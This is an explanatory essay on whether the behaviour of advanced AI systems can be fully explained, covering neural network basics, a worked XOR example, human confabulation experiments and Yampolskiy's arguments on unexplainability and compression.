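# Can the behaviour of advanced AI systems be fully explained?

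## What it would mean to explain a system's behaviour fully

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using a large set of adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes on examples. These networks recognise faces, play Go and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. No programmer writes the rules for these tasks, so the people who build, use or regulate the networks often want to know why a network gave a particular output. The field that tries to supply such explanations, explainable AI, is young. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched a large database of scientific papers for "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works for 2014 and 960 for 2024.

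Researchers disagree about whether the behaviour of the most capable AI systems can ever be fully explained. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and part arises because "explanation" and "partial" each have several meanings, which a small example can distinguish.

### How a network produces an output

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, a unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight of its own, sums the products and adds one further number, the bias:

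z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The unit then passes z through a simple fixed function. A very common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. After training, the weights and biases stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input.

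Training sets the network's weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. The model cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each token a list of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, describes this list as a shared channel to which every layer adds something. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of ordinary units then transform what has arrived at each position. A token's final list is its starting list plus everything these parts have added. The model converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token, picks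 one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, often hundreds of times for one chatbot answer.

All of it is arithmetic. Anyone who holds the weights can redo the calculation and write down every intermediate number.

### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can come to understand those lines in a course. After training, the network has millions of weights. Its builders can inspect every weight and activation, so in one sense they have a complete description of it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

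Research has moved on since 2019, but the gap remains. Barez and colleagues write of the systems of 2026 that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, a March 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, illustrates how wide the gap can be. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, were trying to get a language model to add two numbers. Their models memorised the sums in the training examples and failed on new ones. The researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and when they came back a model had learned to add. The result surprised them, even though they had chosen the examples and the training procedure themselves.

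Reading the weights helps so little partly because they carry no labels. Another reason, which Barez and colleagues discuss at length, is that a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so a reader cannot label the units one by one.

Some information about a network can be recovered from its weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) introduced a test in which a language model receives the weights of a small network as text and may not run it. In a follow-up, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra worked from about 17,000 weights and reliably reconstructed the layout of the simple game behind the network. It missed the mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole in a game of Whac-A-Mole. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, found that game's three-by-three grid in only 3 of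 10 runs. These tests used language models without tools, so they don't establish a limit on what a person who can run and probe the network might discover. They do show that a reader can learn where things are in a network without knowing what it will do.

### A network small enough to explain

Consider a task with two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), where the right output is 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Logicians call it exclusive or, XOR for short. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simple kind they studied cannot do it. Such a unit in effect draws one straight line across the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line separates the two cases that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. Three units in two layers can do it. Jurafsky and Martin give a set of weights, taken from an earlier textbook:

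- Hidden unit A has weight 1 on each input and bias 0.
- Hidden unit B has weight 1 on each input and bias −1.
- The output unit has weight 1 on A, weight −2 on B and bias 0.

All three units use ReLU. When both inputs are on, unit A computes 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and unit B computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output unit then computes (1 × 2) + (−2 × 1) = 0, the right answer. The other cases work the same way, except that when both inputs are off, B's sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

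| Input 1 | Input 2 | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The six weights, the three biases and the table describe the network but do not explain it. The explanation is that A counts the inputs that are on, B gives 1 only when both are on, and the output unit takes A's count and cancels it in that case. For someone who cares only about behaviour, it is enough to say that the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, which is true for all four possible inputs. This short explanation is also a complete explanation, meaning an account that is faithful to everything the system does (or to everything behind one decision) and that a person can understand.

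However, it is complete only for inputs that are on or off. Give the network 0.5 and 0.5 and it outputs 1, although neither input is on. Working through the weights gives the rule for arbitrary numbers. The output equals the sum of the inputs when that sum is between 0 and 1, 2 minus the sum when it is between 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. This rule is still short, but nobody could have derived it from the four rows of the table. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) describes something similar in a trained network with two hidden ReLU units, which solved XOR by joining two regions into a stripe but did not give the right answers beyond its training data. An explanation is therefore complete only for a particular range of inputs, which for a language model is every text that anyone might type.

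### Faithful and comprehensible explanations

A second network for the same task shows what can go wrong with a good-sounding explanation. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023), the first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the output simply adds the two. One hidden unit responds to "first but not second", the other to "second but not first". On the four on/off inputs this network and the earlier one give identical outputs. (Training can arrive at others again: *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) identifies six qualitatively distinct solutions with two hidden units.)

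Suppose an observer who had seen only the first network's outputs said that it checks whether one input is present without the other. This explanation is plausible and predicts all four outputs correctly, but it is false because the first network counts. The difference matters for inputs other than the original four. At 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the other network outputs 0.

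An explanation of a system's behaviour is faithful if it matches what the system computes, whether or not it sounds plausible. It is comprehensible if a person can understand and use it. A printout of every weight in a language model is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. Someone could easily follow a one-line summary of the model, but the summary may be wrong. Most of the dispute is about whether an explanation of a large system can be both faithful and comprehensible.

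Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, for example by saying that both inputs were on, so unit B cancelled the count. A global explanation covers behaviour on all inputs, as the one-sentence rule does for on/off values. Someone could completely explain one of a chatbot's answers without having a global explanation of the chatbot.

### Explanations from outside and from the system itself

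Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the computations inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that Chris Olah, whose early work helped shape the field, compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Barez and colleagues require such work to deal with the network's internals and to support claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. A reader can intervene on the small network with pencil and paper. With both inputs on, holding unit B at 0 raises the output from 0 to 2, which confirms that B does the cancelling.

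The researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for something, such as a word's topic. In the small network, each hidden unit carries one feature. A carries the number of inputs that are on, and B carries whether both are on. In large networks, single units respond to unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in patterns spread over many units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The whole XOR network is one circuit. A well-known example in language models is a pair of attention heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

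All of these explanations come from an outside investigator. A self-explanation is a person's or system's account of its own behaviour, and language models readily produce one on request. Many also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text produced before the answer. The model generates this text token by token, as it does any other output, and the text does not record the weights and activations that produced it. It can influence the answer, because the model works on everything written so far, but it can still leave out what determined that answer. Barez and colleagues present a "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model interpreting itself may reach internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

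### Three claims behind the word "partial"

Someone who says that any explanation of an AI system is partial may mean that the system cannot report its own reasons. This is true of the XOR network, which outputs only one number. Its hidden layer has the same activations, 1 and 0, whichever single input is on, so the output unit gets no information about which input it was. An outsider was still able to explain the network completely. A language model can produce sentences about itself, so applying the claim to one requires evidence about how those sentences compare with the model's internals.

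A stronger claim is that nobody, inside or outside, can state the system's reasons briefly without error. Lillicrap and Kording support it by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows such a set for Go, where any small number of rules leaves out a good deal of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable systems to be even harder to compress, because they store so many facts about a complicated world (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them). This argument makes the claim plausible but does not prove it; other researchers have offered proofs about the length of explanations. The claim does not rule out an explanation that is as long as the network or occasionally wrong.

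Someone who says that a system's behaviour cannot be fully explained may mean only that nobody has managed it yet. Barez and colleagues agree that present methods fall short, since an analysis may find a part of a model that retrieves facts about Paris and miss other parts that contribute to the same behaviour. They regard such shortcomings as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Lillicrap and Kording were less sure. They thought that people might one day understand a trained network, or that only a superhuman intelligence could. They also thought it might be impossible, and that researchers should perhaps look for a proof of that.

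Even if nobody has a brief, error-free account of a system today, that does not show that one is impossible, however many attempts have failed. Others may also be able to learn about a system that does not produce a description of itself.

The four views that follow differ over which of these claims is true and which of them matters. One view, which the computer scientist Jeff Clune voiced in 2017, is that part of intelligence may not be open to rational explanation. It starts from the inability to report one's own reasons and suggests that nobody else may be able to report them either. Another is that an explanation short enough to understand has to leave something out, however much methods improve. Researchers who hope to recover a network's mechanisms in full accept only the claim that the work is unfinished. Those who think every explanation is selective can accept all three claims, and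 they ask instead what a given explanation is for and whether it includes enough for that purpose.

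## The view that part of intelligence is beyond rational explanation

Jeff Clune, then an assistant professor at the University of Wyoming, suggested that part of intelligence may be impossible to explain. He made the remark to Knight (2017), whose MIT Technology Review article, *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, described networks that puzzled the people who had built them. One steered an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia and had learned to drive from the example of a human driver. Another, Deep Patient, had learned from the hospital records of about 700,000 people. It predicted schizophrenia surprisingly well, although physicians find that notoriously hard, and the head of the team that built it did not know how it did so.

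Clune said that even when people give a reasonable-sounding explanation of their actions, it is probably incomplete, and that the same could well be true of AI. He suggested that perhaps only part of intelligence can, by its nature, be explained rationally, and that the rest is "just instinctual, or subconscious, or inscrutable".

These three adjectives differ in strength. A person is unaware of their own subconscious processes, but a psychologist may still be able to study them. Biologists explain instincts too. Only "inscrutable" implies that nobody could find the explanation. Clune did not say which of the three he would defend, and he offered the idea only as a possibility. He was also one of the people looking inside networks. In 2015 his group showed that certain images could fool a network into detecting objects that were not there, and his collaborator Jason Yosinski built a tool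 that searches for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit.

Knight concluded that people might at some point have to either trust an AI's judgment or do without it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told him not to trust a machine that explains itself no better than people do.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, has made a similar but weaker claim. In an October 2023 interview on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, which *It Has a Mind of its Own* reproduces, he said that people had designed only the learning algorithm, and he likened this to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then produces networks that are good at things, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things". Hinton was describing the state of knowledge at the time, so someone could agree with him and still expect researchers to work it out.

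Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, used a comparison with people to argue that full explanation is impossible. People are black boxes too, he wrote. They cannot say how they recognise faces or what attracts them to a particular person, and they make up reasons for decisions they have already made unconsciously. He took these limits as support for the idea that "unexplainability is a universal impossibility result" for all sufficiently complex intelligences. This argument depends on what psychologists have found out about human self-knowledge, unlike his argument from the length of accurate explanations, which would work just as well if people had perfect insight into themselves.

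### Knowing more than one can say

Long before deep learning, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, a person can pick out a familiar face among thousands, usually without knowing how. Knowledge that a person uses but cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, used a related idea to criticise the AI of his day, in which programmers tried to write down the rules that experts follow. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire skills such as driving and chess. Beginners apply explicit rules, but experts have met so many situations that they simply see what to do. If an interviewer presses experts for rules, they may give the ones that beginners learn, which they no longer use themselves.

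AI research has since confirmed part of this. Networks now recognise faces, although nobody has managed to write adequate rules for doing so. An article in Scientific American suggests a physical reason such rules might be hard to state. In a network, as in a brain, memory is spread across the strengths of many connections. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that even the first digit of a phone number is probably spread over many synapses. Someone trying to report such a memory would therefore have no stored sentence to read out.

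However, other people can sometimes find out things about knowledge that is tacit for the person who has it. Face recognition is an example. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) recounts that brain-imaging studies since 1992 have located a region, the fusiform face area, in which face-responsive cells cluster. In an artificial network, Yosinski found a unit that seemed to respond to faces, and his software indicated that darker eyes and rosier lips would make it respond more strongly. These findings are far from a complete explanation of face recognition, but they go beyond anything that people could have reported by thinking about how they recognise their friends.

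*Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), by contrast, assumes that people who solve a complex task can explain their thinking and justify their decisions, and that they only rarely fall back on "instinct, impulse or intuition". It therefore proposes that any machine with general intelligence should be able to justify itself in a similar way. This description of people certainly fits everyday experience, in which most questions about reasons get a fluent answer. But fluent answers are not necessarily correct, and psychologists have studied their accuracy since at least 1931.

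### Experiments on people's own reasons

In that year Norman Maier published an experiment on problem solving. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it as a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. Maier then asked where the idea had come from. One person answered, "It just dawned on me". A professor of psychology described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned Maier's hint.

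Some of Maier's participants first saw him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of them credited this hint and denied that the swinging cord, which had helped them, played any part. This makes it doubtful that even the participants who named the right hint identified it by observing their own thinking.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected this and much other evidence and added experiments of their own. In the most famous, presented as a consumer survey, they asked passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The 52 participants preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns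 also showed a preference for the right-most item.

In several other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson varied one factor between groups, measured its effect and compared this with what people said about it.

| Task | People | Measured effect | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a detergent, and other things, after memorising word pairs such as "ocean–moon" | 81 | The pairs doubled the share of expected answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody gave the pairs as a reason; about a third accepted the idea on direct questioning |
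| Read a scene from a novel, with or without two descriptive passages | 152 | None detectable | 86% of those who read one of the passages said it had increased the scene's impact |
| Rate a film while a power saw ran outside or the picture was out of focus | 90 | None detectable | 55% of the noise group said the noise had lowered a rating; 27% of the other group said this of the focus |
| Predict how much electric shock one would accept, with or without an assurance of "no permanent damage" | 75 | None detectable | Most said the assurance had made a difference |

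Most people who watched the blurred film correctly said that the focus had not mattered. In other cases, people overlooked real influences and reported some that did not exist.

In one experiment, described in *The Halo Effect* (1977), students even got cause and effect the wrong way round. They watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found the same attributes irritating. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those in the cold group said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

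Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgments by consulting general beliefs about what causes what, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the actual causes. The experiment with the novel supports this. Some participants read the scene without the descriptive passages, then saw the passages and predicted what difference they would have made. Their predictions closely matched the reports of those who had read the full scene, although both were wrong. Reading the full scene seemed to give people no extra knowledge of how the passages had affected them.

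Research on emergencies supports the same conclusion. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that the more witnesses there are, the less likely people are to help someone in distress. Participants persistently denied that the other people present had influenced them, and people who only heard a description of the experiments agreed that the presence of others would make no difference.

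On this account, self-reports tend to be correct when the real cause is conspicuous and is something people expect to have such an effect. A person who says "I jumped because the door slammed" is probably right, but anyone else in the room could have given the same explanation.

### Explaining a choice that one did not make

In the stocking study, it was debatable what a correct answer would have been. Almost thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, elicited explanations that could not be correct. They showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials they covertly swapped the photographs, gave people the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants failed to notice conspicuous mismatches and gave reasons for choosing the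 face in front of them. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Their explanations for swapped choices resembled their ordinary ones in emotional engagement, detail and confidence, so a listener would have found them hard to tell apart.

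The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one. They then secretly switched the contents of the containers, let people sample their supposed choice again and asked why they had preferred it. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or the smell of mango and of the aniseed drink Pernod, they detected no more than half. A later study, *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, notes that many people miss such switches even when researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

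*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had lacked. Choice blindness experiments show very clearly that people can confabulate, which means giving a sincere but false account of their own reasons, made up after the fact. They show less about ordinary explanations. A participant whose chosen photograph has been secretly swapped for another may praise the smile of the new face. That participant may have lost track of the earlier choice and be truthfully describing what is attractive about the new face. This would be wrong as an explanation of the choice, but a participant whose photograph was not swapped might say the same kind of thing and be right.

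The most dramatic confabulations come from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons tried to control it by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech. Each half processes what lies on the opposite side of the point where the eyes are fixed, and controls the opposite hand. An experimenter can therefore show a picture only to the half that cannot talk about it.

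In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of the brain of a patient they called P.S., and a snowy scene to the right half. From a set of other pictures, his right hand then picked a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the left half, which had to explain both choices, had not been shown the snow. P.S. said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

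Yampolskiy cites the split-brain experiments as evidence that people are black boxes. The experiments show that the part of the brain that talks can produce a reason for an action that began in another part. But they involved a small number of patients with severed connections between the brain's hemispheres, so other evidence is needed to establish how often this happens in intact brains.

### How much the experiments establish about people

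Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, among other critics of these findings, argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on when a person gives it and what it is about. Someone who multiplies two numbers aloud is voicing intermediate results as they attend to them, which can be good evidence of how they are solving the problem. A shopper asked afterwards why one pair of stockings seemed best may be trying to reconstruct something they never attended to. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion, since nearly all of them relied on asking people about causes after the event.

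Better questioning may also help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness procedure, but had a trained interviewer help people describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. People noticed most of the swaps involving those choices. This suggests that people lose less information about their choices than the original experiments imply. But a person can notice a swap just by remembering which face they chose, without knowing why they chose it.

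Other critics objected soon after 1977 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several related studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed one study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, and found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They thought researchers would do better to study the conditions under which people have such access.

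A commenter on *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a more specific doubt about a 1966 experiment. People who had taken a pill tolerated shocks four times as strong as other participants did, but only three of the 12 connected the pill with their tolerance. The commenter wondered whether enough people notice such an influence to account for the difference between the groups. If so, those who denied that the pill had affected them could have been right.

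In the detergent experiment, memorising the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, which implies that about half of the people who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may well have been telling the truth. To check for something like this, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many people the word pairs had influenced for each of eight expected answers, and compared this with how many said they had been influenced. The number who reported an influence ranged from 0% to 244% of the estimate. So for some words nobody noticed the influence, and for others far more people claimed an influence than can have experienced one. This is hard to reconcile with people having reliable insight into why they answered as they did, even if some individual explanations were true.

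In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks found the evidence for such influences weak in general. They defended the participants in the stockings study by arguing that position need not have influenced anyone directly. A shopper might inspect the pairs from left to right and keep switching to the newest one unless it seems worse than the one before. If the stockings are identical, the shopper will end up with the pair on the far right. Because the shopper decides by comparing quality, the shopper would be fairly accurate in saying that the last pair seemed the best, and accurate in denying having chosen it for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might produce the effect.

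*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself. On this view, a person could be expected to observe only the process, so not knowing its causes would not be a failure of introspection.

These replies succeed in part, because they make it doubtful that the shoppers were wrong about everything that went through their minds. But the shoppers' answers would still not have helped a shopkeeper find out why the right-most pair sells best, and neither reply explains why the students who watched the cold teacher got cause and effect backwards. On balance, the experiments give good reason to think that people often misreport what influenced them, especially when they would not expect the influence. But Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they thought people would be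 wrong in them, so the error rates don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life.

### From people to intelligence in general

Someone who wants to derive Clune's suggestion, in its strongest form, from this evidence needs to add two assumptions to it:

- People often cannot give a true account of why they did something.
- This results from the nature of intelligence, so it holds for any sufficiently intelligent system.
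- What a system cannot truthfully report about itself, no outside investigator can find out.
- Therefore, some of what any sufficiently intelligent system does is beyond anyone's explanation.

The claim that the limitation comes from intelligence itself has much less evidence behind it than the claim about people. All of the experiments studied humans, who have one kind of brain, and none compared more intelligent systems with less intelligent ones. The inability to report reasons is also not unique to intelligent systems, since the three-unit XOR network cannot report anything about itself. Machines may share the human weakness, and researchers can test this directly on language models.

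One argument for a link with intelligence does not depend on self-report. Aaron Bornstein, the neuroscientist who wrote the Nautilus article, observed that researchers who study artificial networks run into some of the same trouble as those who study brains. Martha Farah, for instance, described a worry that brain images are "more researcher inventions than researcher observations", and people who interpret artificial networks face a similar danger of seeing what they expect to see. Bornstein suggested that if the same problem appears in two such different systems, it may be an obstacle to studying intelligence itself.

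This is a reasonable conjecture, but the two fields could share an obstacle simply because both study very large numbers of connected units and use the same methods, which Yosinski and others borrow deliberately. Being hard to explain is not enough to show intelligence, since weather systems are hard to explain too. Artificial networks are also easier to inspect than brains. Brain researchers needed scanners to find a region that responds to faces, whereas Yosinski could look at any unit through the code.

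The assumption about outside investigators fails most clearly. Nisbett and Wilson could say that shoppers had overlooked the effect of position only because they had discovered it themselves. Maier knew which hint had worked, and Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew about the snow. An experimenter can show that someone's account of a cause is false only by having better evidence about the cause than that person has. Experiments of this kind can therefore never provide an example of a cause that nobody can find, and they leave open whether such causes exist.

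Outsiders do not always do well either. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident, after trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments, and they admitted that the reason for it was "not obvious". When they designed their experiments, they also predicted which factors would matter, and their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They corrected their mistakes by comparing groups, which showed that being on the right made a pair more likely to be chosen. But the comparison could not show which of the shoppers who took the right-most pair would have taken it from another position, so the experimenters had found a real cause without fully explaining any single person's choice.

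Part of this difficulty comes from working with people. An experimenter cannot send a shopper back to the moment before the choice, rearrange the stockings and see what happens. An investigator can do this with an artificial network by running the same weights on the same input again with one thing changed. Nautilus gives an example of such probing. Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech studied a network that answers questions about pictures but can look at only a small patch at a time. When asked whether a room's window had drapes, the network first looked at the bottom of the picture instead of the window, and stopped if there was a bed. Windows with drapes in its training pictures apparently tended to be in bedrooms. The network could not report this, but the investigators discovered it by tracking where the network looked.

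The same article describes an electronic circuit that seemed even more mysterious. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The software tried thousands of arrangements and found one that worked almost perfectly with fewer components than an engineer would have used. Several of these components were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working properly without them. Thompson took it apart and, after several experiments, found that the unconnected components affected their neighbours through small electrical fields. This also explained why the circuit failed when he changed the temperature or copied the layout to other components. The design, which no person had thought of and no one at first understood, had an ordinary physical explanation, although the circuit was very small compared with a language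 model.

### Reasons and causes

Clune's suggestion can also be read more modestly, as a claim only about rational explanation. A rational explanation of an action gives the reasons that counted in its favour, such as that the stockings were well made. The position of the stockings on the table helped cause people's choices, but it gave them no reason to prefer one pair over another. If some behaviour has causes but no reasons, then part of intelligence is beyond rational explanation, which would probably not surprise anyone who has read the experiments on human judgment.

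On this reading, however, the suggestion is compatible with complete explanation. An account of a system can be faithful and comprehensible without making the system's behaviour look sensible. "It looks for a bed" explains how Batra's network answers a question about drapes, even though it reflects badly on the network. Someone who insists on finding a respectable reason for every output will sometimes fail, or will invent one, as P.S. did with his shovel.

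*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from human explanation. People have long explained and justified actions without knowing how their brains compute, so the book concludes that it is a mistake to pursue explainable AI by investigating the structure of neural networks. People can indeed give reasons without brain science. But the conclusion depends on human explanations being successful, and they can succeed in keeping a conversation going or satisfying a colleague without being true. The choice-blindness participants gave explanations that would have passed in an ordinary conversation.

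For many everyday purposes, people's explanations of their own behaviour are also true. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) concedes that people cannot fully reason about their own minds, and gives the example of an employee who is late because the bus was cancelled and they had to walk. This explanation requires no "bottomless introspection". Nisbett and Wilson would also expect it to be correct, because a cancelled bus is conspicuous and everybody knows that it makes people late. The employer could check it with the bus company. An AI system's output may depend on patterns that are neither conspicuous nor familiar, and in those cases the success of everyday explanations is much less reassuring.

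Anyone who still believes that no investigator could explain the most capable systems needs an argument that doesn't rest on the failures of human self-knowledge. Tommi Jaakkola, a professor at MIT, gave Knight a simpler reason for pessimism, unrelated to instinct or the subconscious. He said a person might understand a very small network, but one with thousands of units in each of perhaps hundreds of layers becomes "quite un-understandable".

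## The argument that an understandable explanation must leave something out

Jaakkola worried that a large network may have too many parts for anyone to follow. Yampolskiy turned that worry into an argument meant to hold however good the methods of explanation become. His 2019 paper defines two limits. Unexplainability means that nobody can explain certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

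As he words them, these two limits are nearly equivalent, although he presents them as complementary, one belonging to the explainer and the other to the listener. If no person can fully understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible, and the reverse also holds. His arguments for the two limits differ, since he bases unexplainability on the length of accurate explanations and incomprehensibility mostly on the intelligence of the audience.

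Neither limit applies to every AI system. Yampolskiy accepts that a program for a narrow task such as tic-tac-toe can be completely explainable. He is concerned with superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted situations, and he expects a range of cases between the two.

### A loan application with a hundred features

According to the argument from length, a large network's decision may depend on billions of factors. An explanation that lists them all is only a copy of the network, while one that lists a few omits factors that helped produce the decision. Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that considers a hundred facts about a loan applicant but explains its decision by citing only the one or two most important.

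Suppose a system decides on a loan by adding up one contribution from each of 100 features, and approves the loan if the total is above zero. Two features, income and years in the same job, together contribute +3.0. The other 98 contribute −0.05 each, or −4.9 together. The total is −1.9, so the system refuses the loan. Someone given an explanation that included only the two largest contributions would predict an approval.

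However, a much better short explanation of the same numbers is that two features counted strongly in the applicant's favour, but 98 small marks against her outweighed them. If she were also told that the two features added 3.0 and that each small mark took away 0.05, she could work out that she would have to remove 39 marks to get the loan. If the 98 contributions had all differed from one another, the short explanation would still have been true, but she would have needed the whole list to find out which changes would be enough. So the example shows that picking the largest factors is a poor way to shorten an explanation, not that every short explanation of the decision is false.

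Real networks are harder to summarise than this one. In a network with several layers, the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others, so there may be no fixed list of contributions to add up.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), the host Lucas Perry objected that adults often compress their reasons into a sentence a child can follow. Such a sentence loses detail but still explains something. Yampolskiy answered that compression either keeps everything or loses something, and that an explanation that loses something is not accurate. He then conceded that the loss may be unimportant when the explainer and listener are nearly equal in intelligence and the explainer skips only the last variable. As the gap in intelligence grows, he expects the explanation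 to cover less and less of the decision. This makes incompleteness a matter of degree, so the strength of the argument depends on how much is lost.

He also considers avoiding the loss by limiting the system to decisions it can explain. He rejects this because the system would then sometimes miss the best decision.

### Counting the possible descriptions

Yampolskiy argues that some loss is unavoidable by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which lets a computer restore the original file exactly. He reasons that a useful explanation must be simpler than the full model yet keep all the information relevant to the decision. But no lossless compression method can shorten every file. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones (counting the empty string), so no method can give each N-bit string its own shorter string.

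The standard measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The characters "01" repeated a million times have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because one line of code prints them all. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high Kolmogorov complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them. The choice of programming language makes little difference. A program in one language can begin with a translator for another, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount.

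A table with 1,024 rows, one for each possible input, completely describes any system that takes 10 bits as input and answers yes or no. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than 1 in 16 million of these systems have a description at least 25 bits shorter than the table. Yet one of these systems answers yes exactly when most of the input bits are on, and that rule determines all 1,024 rows of its table.

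There are far more possible systems than short descriptions, so a system picked at random almost certainly has no short description. But trained networks aren't picked at random. Training succeeds because the examples contain regularities, and the network must use some of them to do well on new inputs. Its weights are already a drastic compression of its behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts has 470 digits, yet a small language model with a billion weights stores its response to all of them in about 16 billion bits. The counting argument doesn't settle whether a description a thousand times shorter than the weights exists.

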